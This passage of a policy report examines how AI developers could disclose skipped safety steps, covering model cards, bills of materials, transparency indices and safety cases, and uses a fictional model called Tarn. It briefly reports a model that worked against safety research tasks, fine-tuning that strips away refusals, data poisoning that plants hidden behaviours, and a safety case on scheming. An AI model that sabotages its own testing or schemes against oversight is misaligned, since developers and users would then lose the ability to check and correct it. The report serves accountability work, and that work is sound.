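If a company fine-tunes Tarn on its own documents, the training might undo Tarn's refusals, as further training undid circuit breaking in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. Nobody knows whether the data filter, which would be a second safeguard, was applied, so the company should assume that it wasn't and repeat the biology and refusal tests on its own version. The missing weeks of outside testing matter less to this company, because its training will change the model anyway.

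An auditor might begin with the five steps marked "done", because a developer that wanted to mislead people would be more likely to write a false "done" than to invent an omission. The auditor would ask for the logs, check that the hashes match RC4, and compare the eight entries with the registered plan to see whether the record left out a step. After 31 July, the auditor could also check whether the company had finished the outside testing. If it hadn't, the company would need to give its users a new entry with a new reason. Any holders who checked the record could still learn of a bad result at that point.

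### Whether the record becomes paperwork

There is good evidence that forms like this can become routine. Tern is a tool that generates bills of materials, and according to a proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub, one licence field read NOASSERTION in 99.99% of the documents it produced. The proposal was to shorten the documents by leaving out the field whenever it read NOASSERTION. This would make them easier to read, but a reader could no longer tell an explicit NOASSERTION from a field that the tool had never considered.

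People can also avoid a requirement by changing what it applies to. When the deadline for the federal AI practices arrived, some agencies had met them, others had reclassified their AI uses, and a few appeared to have missed the date, according to FedScoop. At the Department of Health and Human Services, only two of nearly 450 listed uses fell into the category that requires the stricter practices, and the department had downgraded several systems it once considered potentially significant. FedScoop said it was unclear whether the department had misclassified anything. An AI developer could avoid a test by marking it "not applicable" or leaving it out of the plan.

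Waivers with a real signature can also fail if they don't reach the people who need them. The presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that NASA had imposed a launch constraint because of damage to the seals in the booster rockets. A manager then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. Senior officials responsible for approving the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

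These failures are reasons to keep the record short and to attach consequences to it. Tern's field was nearly always blank because software set its value by default, so an omission record should have no default status, and a person should write the reason. Only steps that the developer did not complete as planned need a full entry, and Tarn has three of these. Marking a step "Not applicable" should require an approver as well as a reason. The registered plan lets an outsider notice if a test disappears from the list. The Challenger case suggests that a repeated omission should go to someone more senior each time, instead of back to the manager who approved the last one.

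If buyers accept a model whatever the record contains, developers will learn to fill it in carelessly. A buyer could refuse to deploy a model while any step it considers essential is marked "unknown" or "withheld", which would give the developer a commercial reason to look for the missing log. CISA similarly allows recipients to treat a bill of materials as incomplete if essential data is withheld.

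## Model cards and system cards

A developer publishing an omission record would probably put it in the model card, which downstream holders usually open first. Model cards already have sections on testing, risks and limitations where the record would fit. But developers use those sections mainly to describe the work they did, and the format encourages this.

### From two pages to a hundred

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and eight co-authors proposed the model card in 2018, after researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made errors disproportionately often on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* recommended that developers break down their test results by group, so that readers could see when a model did well on average but badly for some people. The card would be one or two pages long and have nine sections.

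"Model Cards for Model Reporting" let developers adapt the sections to the model, keep proprietary training techniques private and give only minimal information about training data. Its two sample cards covered a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. Buyers of such models mostly need to know how often the models make mistakes and about whom, so giving developers this freedom did little harm. But it also means that developers can leave something out without breaking any rule.

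Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, where the card became the front page of each model's repository. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has more sections than the original and divides the writing among three roles: a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", who understands how technology affects society. Many sections are optional. In its online course, Hugging Face tells publishers that they don't have to provide a card, but encourages them to fill in as much as they can. When Hugging Face asked users which section they read first, the one on bias, risks and limitations, where readers would look for untested dangers, came second. Users also called it the hardest to write.

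The leading AI companies now publish much longer system cards. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly 100 printed pages. Some consisted mainly of capability scores, and others gave more space to safety tests or to the decision to release the model. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Google divided its safety claims about Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a frontier-safety report and a supplement on methods. Someone who downloads only the model card could wrongly conclude that Google never ran a test described in one of the other documents.

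### Where a skipped step could appear

Almost every section of a card has room to record a skipped safety step. The table includes the nine original sections and one that Hugging Face added.

| Section | Skipped step that could appear there | Why it usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | A training safeguard that the developer left out | The prompts cover techniques the developer applied |
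| Intended use | A use for which nobody tested the model | A developer can advise against a use without mentioning tests |
| Factors and metrics | Languages, groups or conditions missing from the tests | The developer chooses which ones are relevant |
| Training data | Filtering that did not take place | Hugging Face asks for one or two sentences |
| Evaluation data and quantitative analyses | A test that the developer dropped or cut short | There is no list of planned tests to compare with the results |
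| Ethical considerations | A danger that nobody examined | A general warning is enough to fill the space |
| Caveats and recommendations | Any of these | The original outline has no prompts for this section |
| Societal impact assessment (Hugging Face) | A missing test for violent or sexual content | The whole section is optional |

The last row comes closest to an omission record. Hugging Face suggests that developers state whether they have tested the model for risks such as non-consensual intimate imagery, and a developer could answer "no". But a developer can also delete the section, and a reader cannot tell whether it was left out deliberately or by oversight.

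Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or the conditions under which the model failed. Such a warning alone doesn't show whether the developer spent months trying to break the safeguards or copied the text from another card.

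Longer cards give more detail about the tests that took place, but readers still have to work out what is missing. They can do this by comparing a card with earlier ones, which show what it might be expected to include. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card for two Claude models from 2026 with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Anthropic may still have run the underlying checks, but a customer who notices the omission can ask whether it did.

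Software can make gaps in a model card easier to see, but it cannot explain them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes a tool that rearranges an existing card into a standard template and writes "Not available." wherever it finds nothing. Like NOASSERTION in a bill of materials, the phrase can mean either that a test was skipped or that it was not reported. The paper's second tool writes a new card from the files in a model's repository and any associated paper, so even an error-free version could not report a decision that nobody wrote down. Of 48 cards it produced, 26 were entirely correct.

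### What surveys of model cards measure

*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) describes a 2024 study of 32,111 Hugging Face model cards, in which developers were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A downstream holder would look for skipped safety steps in the limitations and evaluation sections.

More recently, Chae and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for safety-related words, using risk categories from the US standards agency NIST. They also checked for licences and acceptable use policies, which set out what users may not do with a model.

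| What Chae and colleagues looked for | Models | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Popularity did not predict how much a card covered, as differences in downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords (R² < 0.01). All 500 models were popular, so this doesn't show how their cards compare with those of obscure models. The developer mattered more than popularity. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many of the keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

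The keyword counts measure mentions, and a card can mention a danger without reporting a test for it. Even a card stating that the developer had not tested for biological risks would count. Some of the keywords are also broad. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that praises a model's "coding capabilities" would count. The information security list includes "capabilities" and "availability". These were the two most common categories, with matches in 256 and 288 cards, and some of the matches probably have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The 75.2% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of cards with useful safety information.

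Mentions are still somewhat informative. In a study of 7,902 Hugging Face projects, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found that developers who documented risks were also much more likely to document evaluations. The developers of 789 high performers from the site's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable, so a buyer can't assume that a model with a high leaderboard position has better safety documentation.

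A survey of model cards alone can also overstate what is missing. Xu and colleagues scored 26 code-writing models on how well their developers documented 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, wages and energy use. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 based on the cards alone, and 2.82 once the researchers followed the developers' links to papers and other documents. An automatic tool had listed one model's energy use as missing, although the linked paper gave it as 131 megawatt-hours. The numbers may differ for safety tests, but a downstream holder should still read the linked documents before deciding that a developer skipped something. It also helps to check which model each document describes, because Xu and colleagues found links to evidence about a different model or version.

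### Evaluation Cards and unreported tests

Even when a developer publishes a test score, readers may not know enough about the test to use the score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with a public tool that collects scores from developers, leaderboards and independent testers. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

The tool checks whether each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method comes with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, these are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests in which the model carries out tasks with tools also need a plan and a statement of limits. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the researchers could compare developers'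 entries with those from independent testers. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the independent entries included 16.6% of them on average.

A separate completeness score measures how fully each benchmark is documented. The tool checks for 28 items, including the benchmark's purpose, scoring rules, intended uses and known limitations, and gives partial credit for incomplete ones. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.107, equivalent to three of the 28 items. The tool's limited coverage probably explains part of the shortfall, because it had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The score does not measure a benchmark's quality, so a thoroughly documented benchmark can still be a poor test.

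A developer can also run an evaluation and never report it, which is harder to detect. Reuel and colleagues write that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which creates gaps that are "extremely difficult to define". Their tool uses only published material, so it can flag a score reported without its settings but not a test whose score was never published. They rely on test plans registered in advance to cover decisions made before or during testing, but the tool's field for linking to such a plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

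Independent repetition would reduce reliance on what developers choose to publish, but it is rare. A single party reported all the results for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings may explain many of these disagreements, which is why the missing settings matter. Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for general ones. That helps a holder who wants a second opinion on a public safety benchmark, but not on a developer's in-house tests.

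### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of individual documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, published in December, judged 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to policies on misuse. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, but the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so only part of the fall reflects companies becoming more secretive. Some clearly did, withholding information they had disclosed in earlier years.

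Several of the index's indicators concern safety steps. A company earns the point for risk evaluation if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release. A company without the point may still have run the tests. The indicator for mitigations also requires both testing them and disclosing the results. A buyer can therefore use the index to see which companies are generally open, but still has to ask whether an unreported test was run or skipped.

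The scores also depend on the companies' effort. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index and scored considerably higher than the other six, whose reports the research team compiled. The assessed models are also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 among them.

### Formats that would expose a gap

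Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for open-weight models that includes several parts of an omission record. Developers would fill in a space headed "Not evaluated or insufficiently tested" and describe any "resource constraints affecting evaluation scope". They would answer yes or no to whether they used safety-specific training and whether anyone attacked the model to find weaknesses. They would mark the model as "resistant", "vulnerable" or "not tested" for leaks of its hidden instructions. The card also covers influences inherited from other models.

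Other parts of the template are ambiguous. For example, there is a single box next to "Resists role-play jailbreaks", and an empty box could mean that the model failed the test or that the developer never ran it. Replacing each single box with "passed", "failed" and "not tested" would fix this and take little work. The template also has no place for the name of whoever approved an omission, and it doesn't require the developer to compare the card with an earlier plan.

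STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists the details that a model report should include about each test so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the test was, beginning with tests for chemical and biological dangers. A reader could use STREAM as a checklist to notice that a developer had not explained how it obtained a published score. The standard is less useful for finding a test that the report omits.

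Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI want companies to report safety test results from before and after they add safeguards. Testing the model without safeguards measures what it could do if someone removed them, and testing the finished version measures how well they work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies rarely evaluated both versions.

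A small experiment in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why one result is not enough. The team tested four older models. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking chemistry questions to estimate what each model knew. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon and counted how often the models complied.

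| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky by knowledge scores alone. Compliance rates alone make o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 could give an attacker who broke its safeguards far more useful information. A company that plans to fine-tune a model needs the knowledge scores most, because fine-tuning can remove refusals, while one that will use the model unchanged depends more on the compliance rates. If every card had a column for each, a skipped test would show up as a blank.

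This approach works less well for safeguards applied early in training. A developer that filtered dangerous biology out of its pre-training data has no "before" version to test unless it also trains an unfiltered model, as O'Brien and colleagues did. That would be extremely expensive for a large model. The developer could still write "no unfiltered version exists" in the first column, so that readers don't mistake the filtered model's score for a measure of the filter's effect.

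### Do readers benefit from more disclosure?

Chae and colleagues cite the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who made a well-known argument in 2011 that compulsory disclosure doesn't work. In their view, documents such as privacy notices often fail to inform people. These documents also cost money to produce, crowd out more useful information and can favour large companies over small ones. Longer model cards could have all these effects.

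Chae and colleagues reply that these failures mostly involve ordinary consumers, whereas the people who read model cards have technical skills. Some evidence supports this. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card with evaluation details for a model that detects images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell and four other specialists welcomed it in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), writing that it gave people in the field, for the first time, the information they needed to use such a system as effectively as possible. These readers had been asking for this information and knew how to use it.

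But even skilled readers may not have time to read 30,000 words for each model. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations, and all the policy specialists among them wanted clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical results. Skilled readers also can't detect an omission that the developer never mentioned. An experienced engineer who would understand "outside testing cut from six weeks to one" in seconds can't infer it from a page of good scores.

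The reply is therefore a better argument for short, specific disclosures than for longer cards. Chae and colleagues partly accept this and advise against giving readers too many items, but their template has dozens of boxes and runs to several pages. A developer could make it more useful by putting the untested items on the first page, where a busy reader would see them, and leaving the rest for specialists.

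### Self-reporting and outside checks

Developers write their own cards and have an interest in looking careful. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits, checks by hosting sites and community testing. They also argue that selective disclosure becomes harder if the card, the use policy and the licence all have to agree. Comparing the three would reveal some contradictions, but not a test that all three leave out.

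Outside testing can add unfavourable results to a card. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 included the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test it. Simula criticised Anthropic for placing this result and other declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. Still, readers could find the result, but only because the institute ran the test and Anthropic published it.

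Outsiders also struggle to check the tests that developers run themselves. Simula found that several of Anthropic's strongest results could not be reproduced because they depended on internal methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It also found that reporting such results was common across the industry. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, who helped to set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, explains a more basic difficulty, which is that outsiders cannot confirm that the model in a published test is the one they are using or that the test transcript is complete.

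Independent evaluators can also leave important information out of their reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that they disclose who they are, what they set out to test, their methods, how much access they had, anything that might have compromised the process, and how others reviewed the work. If an evaluator found nothing wrong but had only one week and could only send prompts to the model, a downstream holder needs to know about both limits before treating the result as evidence of safety.

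## Bills of materials for AI

A company that uses hundreds of models can't have someone reread every model card whenever a problem emerges. It needs records that software can search, such as bills of materials. But software makers designed these documents to list the parts of a product, not to record which tests were skipped.

### How a software bill of materials works

Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and those components contain further components. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list of these components. CISA and its partner agencies expect an SBOM to list each component's name, version, producer, licence and file hash, along with an identifier, a standard code for looking up the component in databases of known flaws. Dependency links show which components need which others.

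Suppose researchers find a flaw in a widely used compression library. A hospital that keeps SBOMs for its software can search them for the library's identifier and the affected versions. It might find the library inside a database program that is part of the system for booking scans. The booking system may never use the flawed code, so the hospital looks for a VEX notice from the supplier and installs a fix if it needs one. Without the SBOMs, it would have to ask every supplier whether its software contains the library.

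Recipients can also check an SBOM against the product. CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to detect components missing from the list.

### When the component is a model

A model has a name, a version, a licence and a hash like any other component, but its ingredients are harder to check. The weights don't record the training data, so a scanning tool can't list the datasets that the author left out. Dependency links also need a broader meaning, because a program needs its compression library to run, but a fine-tuned model runs without the original model. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) therefore has to cover a model's lineage as well as its contents.

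With that information, a company can search its models much as it searches its software. If someone discovers that a popular dataset contains examples planted to give models hidden behaviours, the company can look up which of its models were trained on that dataset or derived from a model that was.

Safety steps fit less well in a bill of materials because they are things the developer did rather than components. A few leave something to list, such as a filtered dataset or an output filter supplied with the weights. But a six-week attack by outside testers adds no component, so the list is the same whether or not the attack took place.

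### The G7's 50 elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The guidance adds 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, to those of an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM).

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Where safety information could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself, including its author and date | Nowhere obvious |
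| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system and how data moves through it | Intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training and licence | Model description, training properties, external references |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The origin, content and sensitivity of the data | Provenance, which includes curation |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs | Nowhere obvious |
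| Security properties | 4 | Cybersecurity measures and certificates | Security controls |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security and operating performance | Security metrics |

The model description covers capabilities, known limitations and lineage. A developer could state there that it had not tested the model for biological risks, although the examples mention only known weaknesses. The developer names its training techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, under training properties. Developers often use this technique to teach refusals, but they also use it to make models more helpful, so naming it doesn't show that the model was trained to refuse. External references link to documents such as a model card or research paper, so they are the natural place for an omission record.

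The security controls section is for describing "implemented" measures, such as input and output filters, training to withstand attacks, and curation of training data. As in most model cards, there is no prompt to list measures that were skipped. The security metrics are scores, such as how well the model resists manipulation.

None of the 50 elements covers tests of dangerous capabilities or steps that the developer skipped, so a developer could complete every element honestly without disclosing that it had cancelled half its safety tests. The working group's purpose was cybersecurity, which mostly means protecting AI systems from attackers, so whether a model could help someone make a pathogen was outside its scope. The group also considered an element for how autonomously a system acts but decided against it, noting that countries might deal with autonomy in other ways, including through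 safety requirements.

### Safety fields in SPDX and CycloneDX

Developers who follow the G7 guidance would normally write the file in SPDX or CycloneDX. SPDX's AI profile is a set of fields for describing AI systems and models. Developers must state a licence for each model, but the fields for limitations and training information are optional.

The "safetyRiskAssessment" field sounds the most promising. According to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* entry, it records the result of a general safety assessment, using categories from an EU method for checking product safety. These differ from the categories in the EU's AI Act. The category doesn't show which tests support it, so two models could have the same rating after very different amounts of testing. Individual scores go in a separate field as pairs of names and values, so a test that never took place has no value to enter. An SPDX sample,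 for example, gives an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of about 0.47.

The next version, SPDX 3.1, introduces a safety profile. *What is new in SPDX 3.1* describes its use for open-source software in safety-critical products, where people currently track security fixes in "spreadsheets if you're lucky". That is a different problem from evaluating a model's dangerous capabilities.

CycloneDX lets authors embed a model card in a model's entry, with fields for technical limitations and ethical considerations. Its declarations, which compare a developer's claims with a list of requirements, are more useful for recording skipped steps. Organisations can use their own internal standards as the requirements.

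Declarations can also record partly completed steps. In an official CycloneDX example, a requirement scores 0.8 for conformance, with a separate score for the assessor's confidence. Authors can attach both evidence and counter-evidence to a claim. If the maker of Tarn, the fictional model in the earlier example, claimed that outside testers had attacked it for six weeks, an assessor could add a counter-claim that they had stopped after one week, with the test log as counter-evidence. The assessor could give a score of 0.17 for one week out of six, but would still have to explain in the rationale that the testers had used an older version. Developers have little reason to collect evidence against themselves, so these fields will probably be most useful to outside assessors.

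Some evidence is too sensitive to publish. CycloneDX's *Evidence Management* describes keeping it in a separate file with restricted access. A developer could then mark a step "done" without publishing the results and still show them to approved readers.

### An entry that points to an omission record

A developer doesn't need to copy a whole omission record into its AIBOM. A link is enough, as in this shortened CycloneDX entry for Tarn:

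```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Tarn",
  "version": "RC4",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4be1..." }],
  "modelCard": {
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": [
        "5 of 8 planned safety steps done; see omission record"
      ]
    }
  },
  "externalReferences": [{
    "type": "other",
    "comment": "Omission record, 12 May",
    "url": "tarn-omission-record.json",
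    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a07d..." }]
  }]
}
```

The first hash identifies the model file. The second identifies the version of the omission record, so a recipient can tell whether the linked record has changed since the developer wrote the entry. The link's type is "other" because CycloneDX has no type for omission records. If the company finishes the outside testing in July, it should publish a new record and a new entry with that record's hash. CISA likewise expects authors to issue a revised SBOM when they learn more about a component.

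The model card can link to the same record. People and software would then rely on one account of the skipped steps, and the developer would have only one to update.

### What existing files contain

Some developers have begun to publish structured data themselves. IBM released machine-readable information about its Granite 4.0 models and their datasets, calling it a first step towards a full AIBOM. Customers can use it to compare models and check them automatically against their own safety and security policies. Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind Granite, said that most of the information needed for a full AIBOM already existed inside the company. Less transparent developers may have more work to do, and IBM suggests that companies that took shortcuts may not want to draw attention to themselves.

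When a model's developers don't publish an AIBOM, tools can generate one from public information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They used a generator from OWASP, the security organisation behind CycloneDX.

| Field | AIBOMs that included it |
|---|---|
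| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The generator also scores each AIBOM for completeness. The average was 54.31 out of 100 and the lowest was 46.6, even though the files contained so little. Only 30 of the 100 points depend on model-card information such as limitations and evaluations, and a file earns many of the others for basics such as a serial number and a link to the model's web page. A buyer that required a score of at least 45 would accept every model in the study.

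The zeros probably have more to do with how the generator works than with what developers documented. Hugging Face's card template has a section on intended use, and it is hard to believe that none of the nearly 98,000 models came with any information about it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. A recipient should therefore check the original card when a generated AIBOM has no safety assessment.

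The study offers a quick way to decide which models to examine first. Among models with a licence, a named dataset and a linked paper, 28.57% had an entry for safety risk, compared with 1.33% of models with none of the three.

Other tools take information from the developer's own systems. *AIGen* (2026) describes one that combines structured records from model development with text written by a language model. In a trial on eight projects, it was accurate for structured fields and less reliable for prose. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a tool that creates a signed AIBOM during training. Development records could show that a data filter never ran, which a tool that reads only the published card cannot detect. Someone would still have to compare those records with the plan, and only the developer can run such a tool.

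### Why a full list was not enough

Even a thoroughly completed AIBOM may contain little information about whether a model is safe to use, a view that a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory reached after trying to build one. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot projects.

In the first pilot, the team designed an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with ten categories, including testing, ethical considerations and usage limits. Filling it in by hand took too much work to be practical at scale, and many entries relied on statements from the model's publisher that nobody could verify. In the second pilot, the team tried the AIBOM on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. For many questions, the information needed was unpublished or unverified. The team recommended giving a source and a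 level of confidence for each answer, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. They also concluded that a list of components doesn't show how they might combine to create a vulnerability.

The third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), replaced much of the questionnaire with automated checks. The team tried it on a compressed version of the smaller gpt-oss model. AIRS blocked a file in a format that can run malicious code when loaded, and it detected a single byte that the researchers had changed in a model file. Its test for contaminated data was much less reliable, scoring 0.646 in a trial with 30 items, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Nathanson and colleagues treat such results as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

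These were small pilots at one laboratory, and the team didn't compare users who had an AIBOM with users who had none. The team's complaint about unverifiable statements applies to omission records too, since a recipient can't easily confirm that a step marked "done" took place. AIRS helps only where a step left some effect on the model. If the developer claims to have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, for example, a recipient can test whether it does. But only eight of AIRS's 41 fields are mandatory, and they cover the model's identity and safe loading, while results from attempts to break the model's safeguards are optional.

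The researchers also found that CycloneDX 1.6 had no clear counterpart for most AIRS categories. Developers could add the missing checks as custom requirements in declarations, but if each developer worded them differently, a buyer's software couldn't compare the results.

### The case for a shared baseline

The main argument for an agreed minimum is that it avoids fragmentation. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that without a common list, customers don't know what to request and toolmakers don't know what to build. Companies may then collect too little information, or spend money on data that does little to manage risk. Allan Friedman previously led work on software bills of materials (SBOMs) in the US government.

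Friedman and Leiserson don't think the G7 guidance fills this gap. They count 48 fields in it, though its own lists contain 50. They object that the elements are "not mandatory", which makes them hard to treat as a minimum, and that some, including security controls, are open-ended. They also say the G7 did not draw on a wide enough range of stakeholders.

The objection that these elements are open-ended is stronger than the objection that they are voluntary. Although CISA's minimum elements for ordinary software don't create new requirements either, buyers can still use them to decide whether an SBOM is complete, because elements such as "component version" leave little room for interpretation. But under "security controls", one developer might write "output filter" and another might describe 20 measures in detail, and both could say they had completed the element.

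Friedman and Leiserson offer 21 fields as a starting point, 12 for datasets and 9 for models. They leave out security controls until people agree on how to describe them. They include data processing history, which would cover filtering, but warn that it is not yet well defined. Evaluation reports and safety analyses appear only as links under "supporting model documentation". Like CISA, they want authors to mark missing information.

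The shorter list would be easier to complete consistently, but it has even less room for safety information than the G7's list. This difference matters little for skipped steps, because neither list has a field for them and both allow links to other documents. If a future baseline required a link to an omission record, a buyer's software could reject any AIBOM without that link, and staff could spend their time reading the records.

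## Safety cases

A link to an omission record can alert a buyer to a skipped step, but the buyer still has to work out how much that step matters. Losing five weeks of outside testing might undermine everything a developer says about a model's safety, or only one minor point. Safety cases are more useful for working this out than the other three kinds of document, because the author has to explain which conclusion each test supports.

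A safety case covers only "a given application in a given operating environment", in the words of the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. A new holder often changes both, so the case needs rechecking after a transfer even if the model stays the same.

### A small safety case

Suppose the company behind Tarn also runs the model on its own website. It writes a safety case for that service while it still expects to finish all eight planned safety steps.

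| Part | What it is | Example from Tarn's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the developer wants to establish | Tarn gives untrained people no serious help with making biological weapons |
| Evidence | A test result or other record that supports a claim | The report on six weeks of attacks by ten outside testers |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim | Skilled testers failed to get dangerous answers, so untrained people will probably fail too |
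| Assumption | Something the developer relies on without testing it | Users cannot switch off the output filter |
| Context | The version, safeguards, users and setting that the case covers | RC4 with its filter, on the company's website, without internet search |

The whole case has a main claim and two supporting claims:

- Main claim: on the company's website, Tarn gives untrained people no serious help with making biological weapons.
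  - Knowledge claim: Tarn knows too little to guide someone through the hardest laboratory steps.
    - Evidence: Tarn's score on the test of dangerous biology.
    - Evidence: its score on the same test after the company fine-tuned it for harm, which should bring out any knowledge that refusals hide.
  - Safeguards claim: untrained people cannot get past Tarn's refusals and output filter.
    - Evidence: the filter's results against known attacks.
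    - Evidence: the six weeks of outside attacks.

The company argues that an attacker needs Tarn to have the knowledge and also needs a way to extract it. Either supporting claim would therefore establish the main claim, and the company argues for both in case one is wrong.

Without the outside attacks, the company has tested the safeguards only against attacks it already knew about. The safeguards claim is then only that Tarn resists known attacks, which can't support the main claim because an attacker may find a new method. The main claim now depends entirely on the knowledge claim. But the company also dropped the harmful fine-tuning test, so a low biology score could mean either that Tarn knows little or that it refused to answer. With both supporting claims in doubt, the company has to finish the tests, limit the service to customers it has vetted, or accept that it hasn't shown Tarn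 to be safe.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar case. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which detect dangerous exchanges, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026 and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February.

### How an argument exposes or hides a gap

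If the company deleted the outside attacks from a list of results, the shorter list would still look complete. In the safety case, the same deletion would leave a claim without enough support, and a careful reader could notice this without seeing the original test plan. But a reader can notice a missing step only if the argument needs it. Tarn's case doesn't mention data filtering, so a reader wouldn't learn from it that the company has no log of the filtering.

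A weak argument can also hide missing evidence. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). One premise was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Google DeepMind described the evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples".

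*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies behind that label. The closest thing was a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. The reviewers also found counterexamples, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, although nobody had been trying to hide anything.

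Broad wording can also hide a skipped step. The Military Aviation Authority warns against claiming that "all identified Hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and simply referring readers to a hazard log. An AI developer could similarly write "all evaluations were satisfactory" and link to a folder of reports. The claim would appear to have evidence, but a reader would have to open every report to discover that one was missing.

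### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Tarn's developer could record its shortened test as a defeater: "Outside testers had one week instead of six and attacked RC3, so the safeguards claim may not hold for RC4." The defeater stays open until the developer finishes the testing, narrows the claim or explains why the doubt doesn't matter. It can serve as an omission record and has the advantage of being attached to the claim it weakens.

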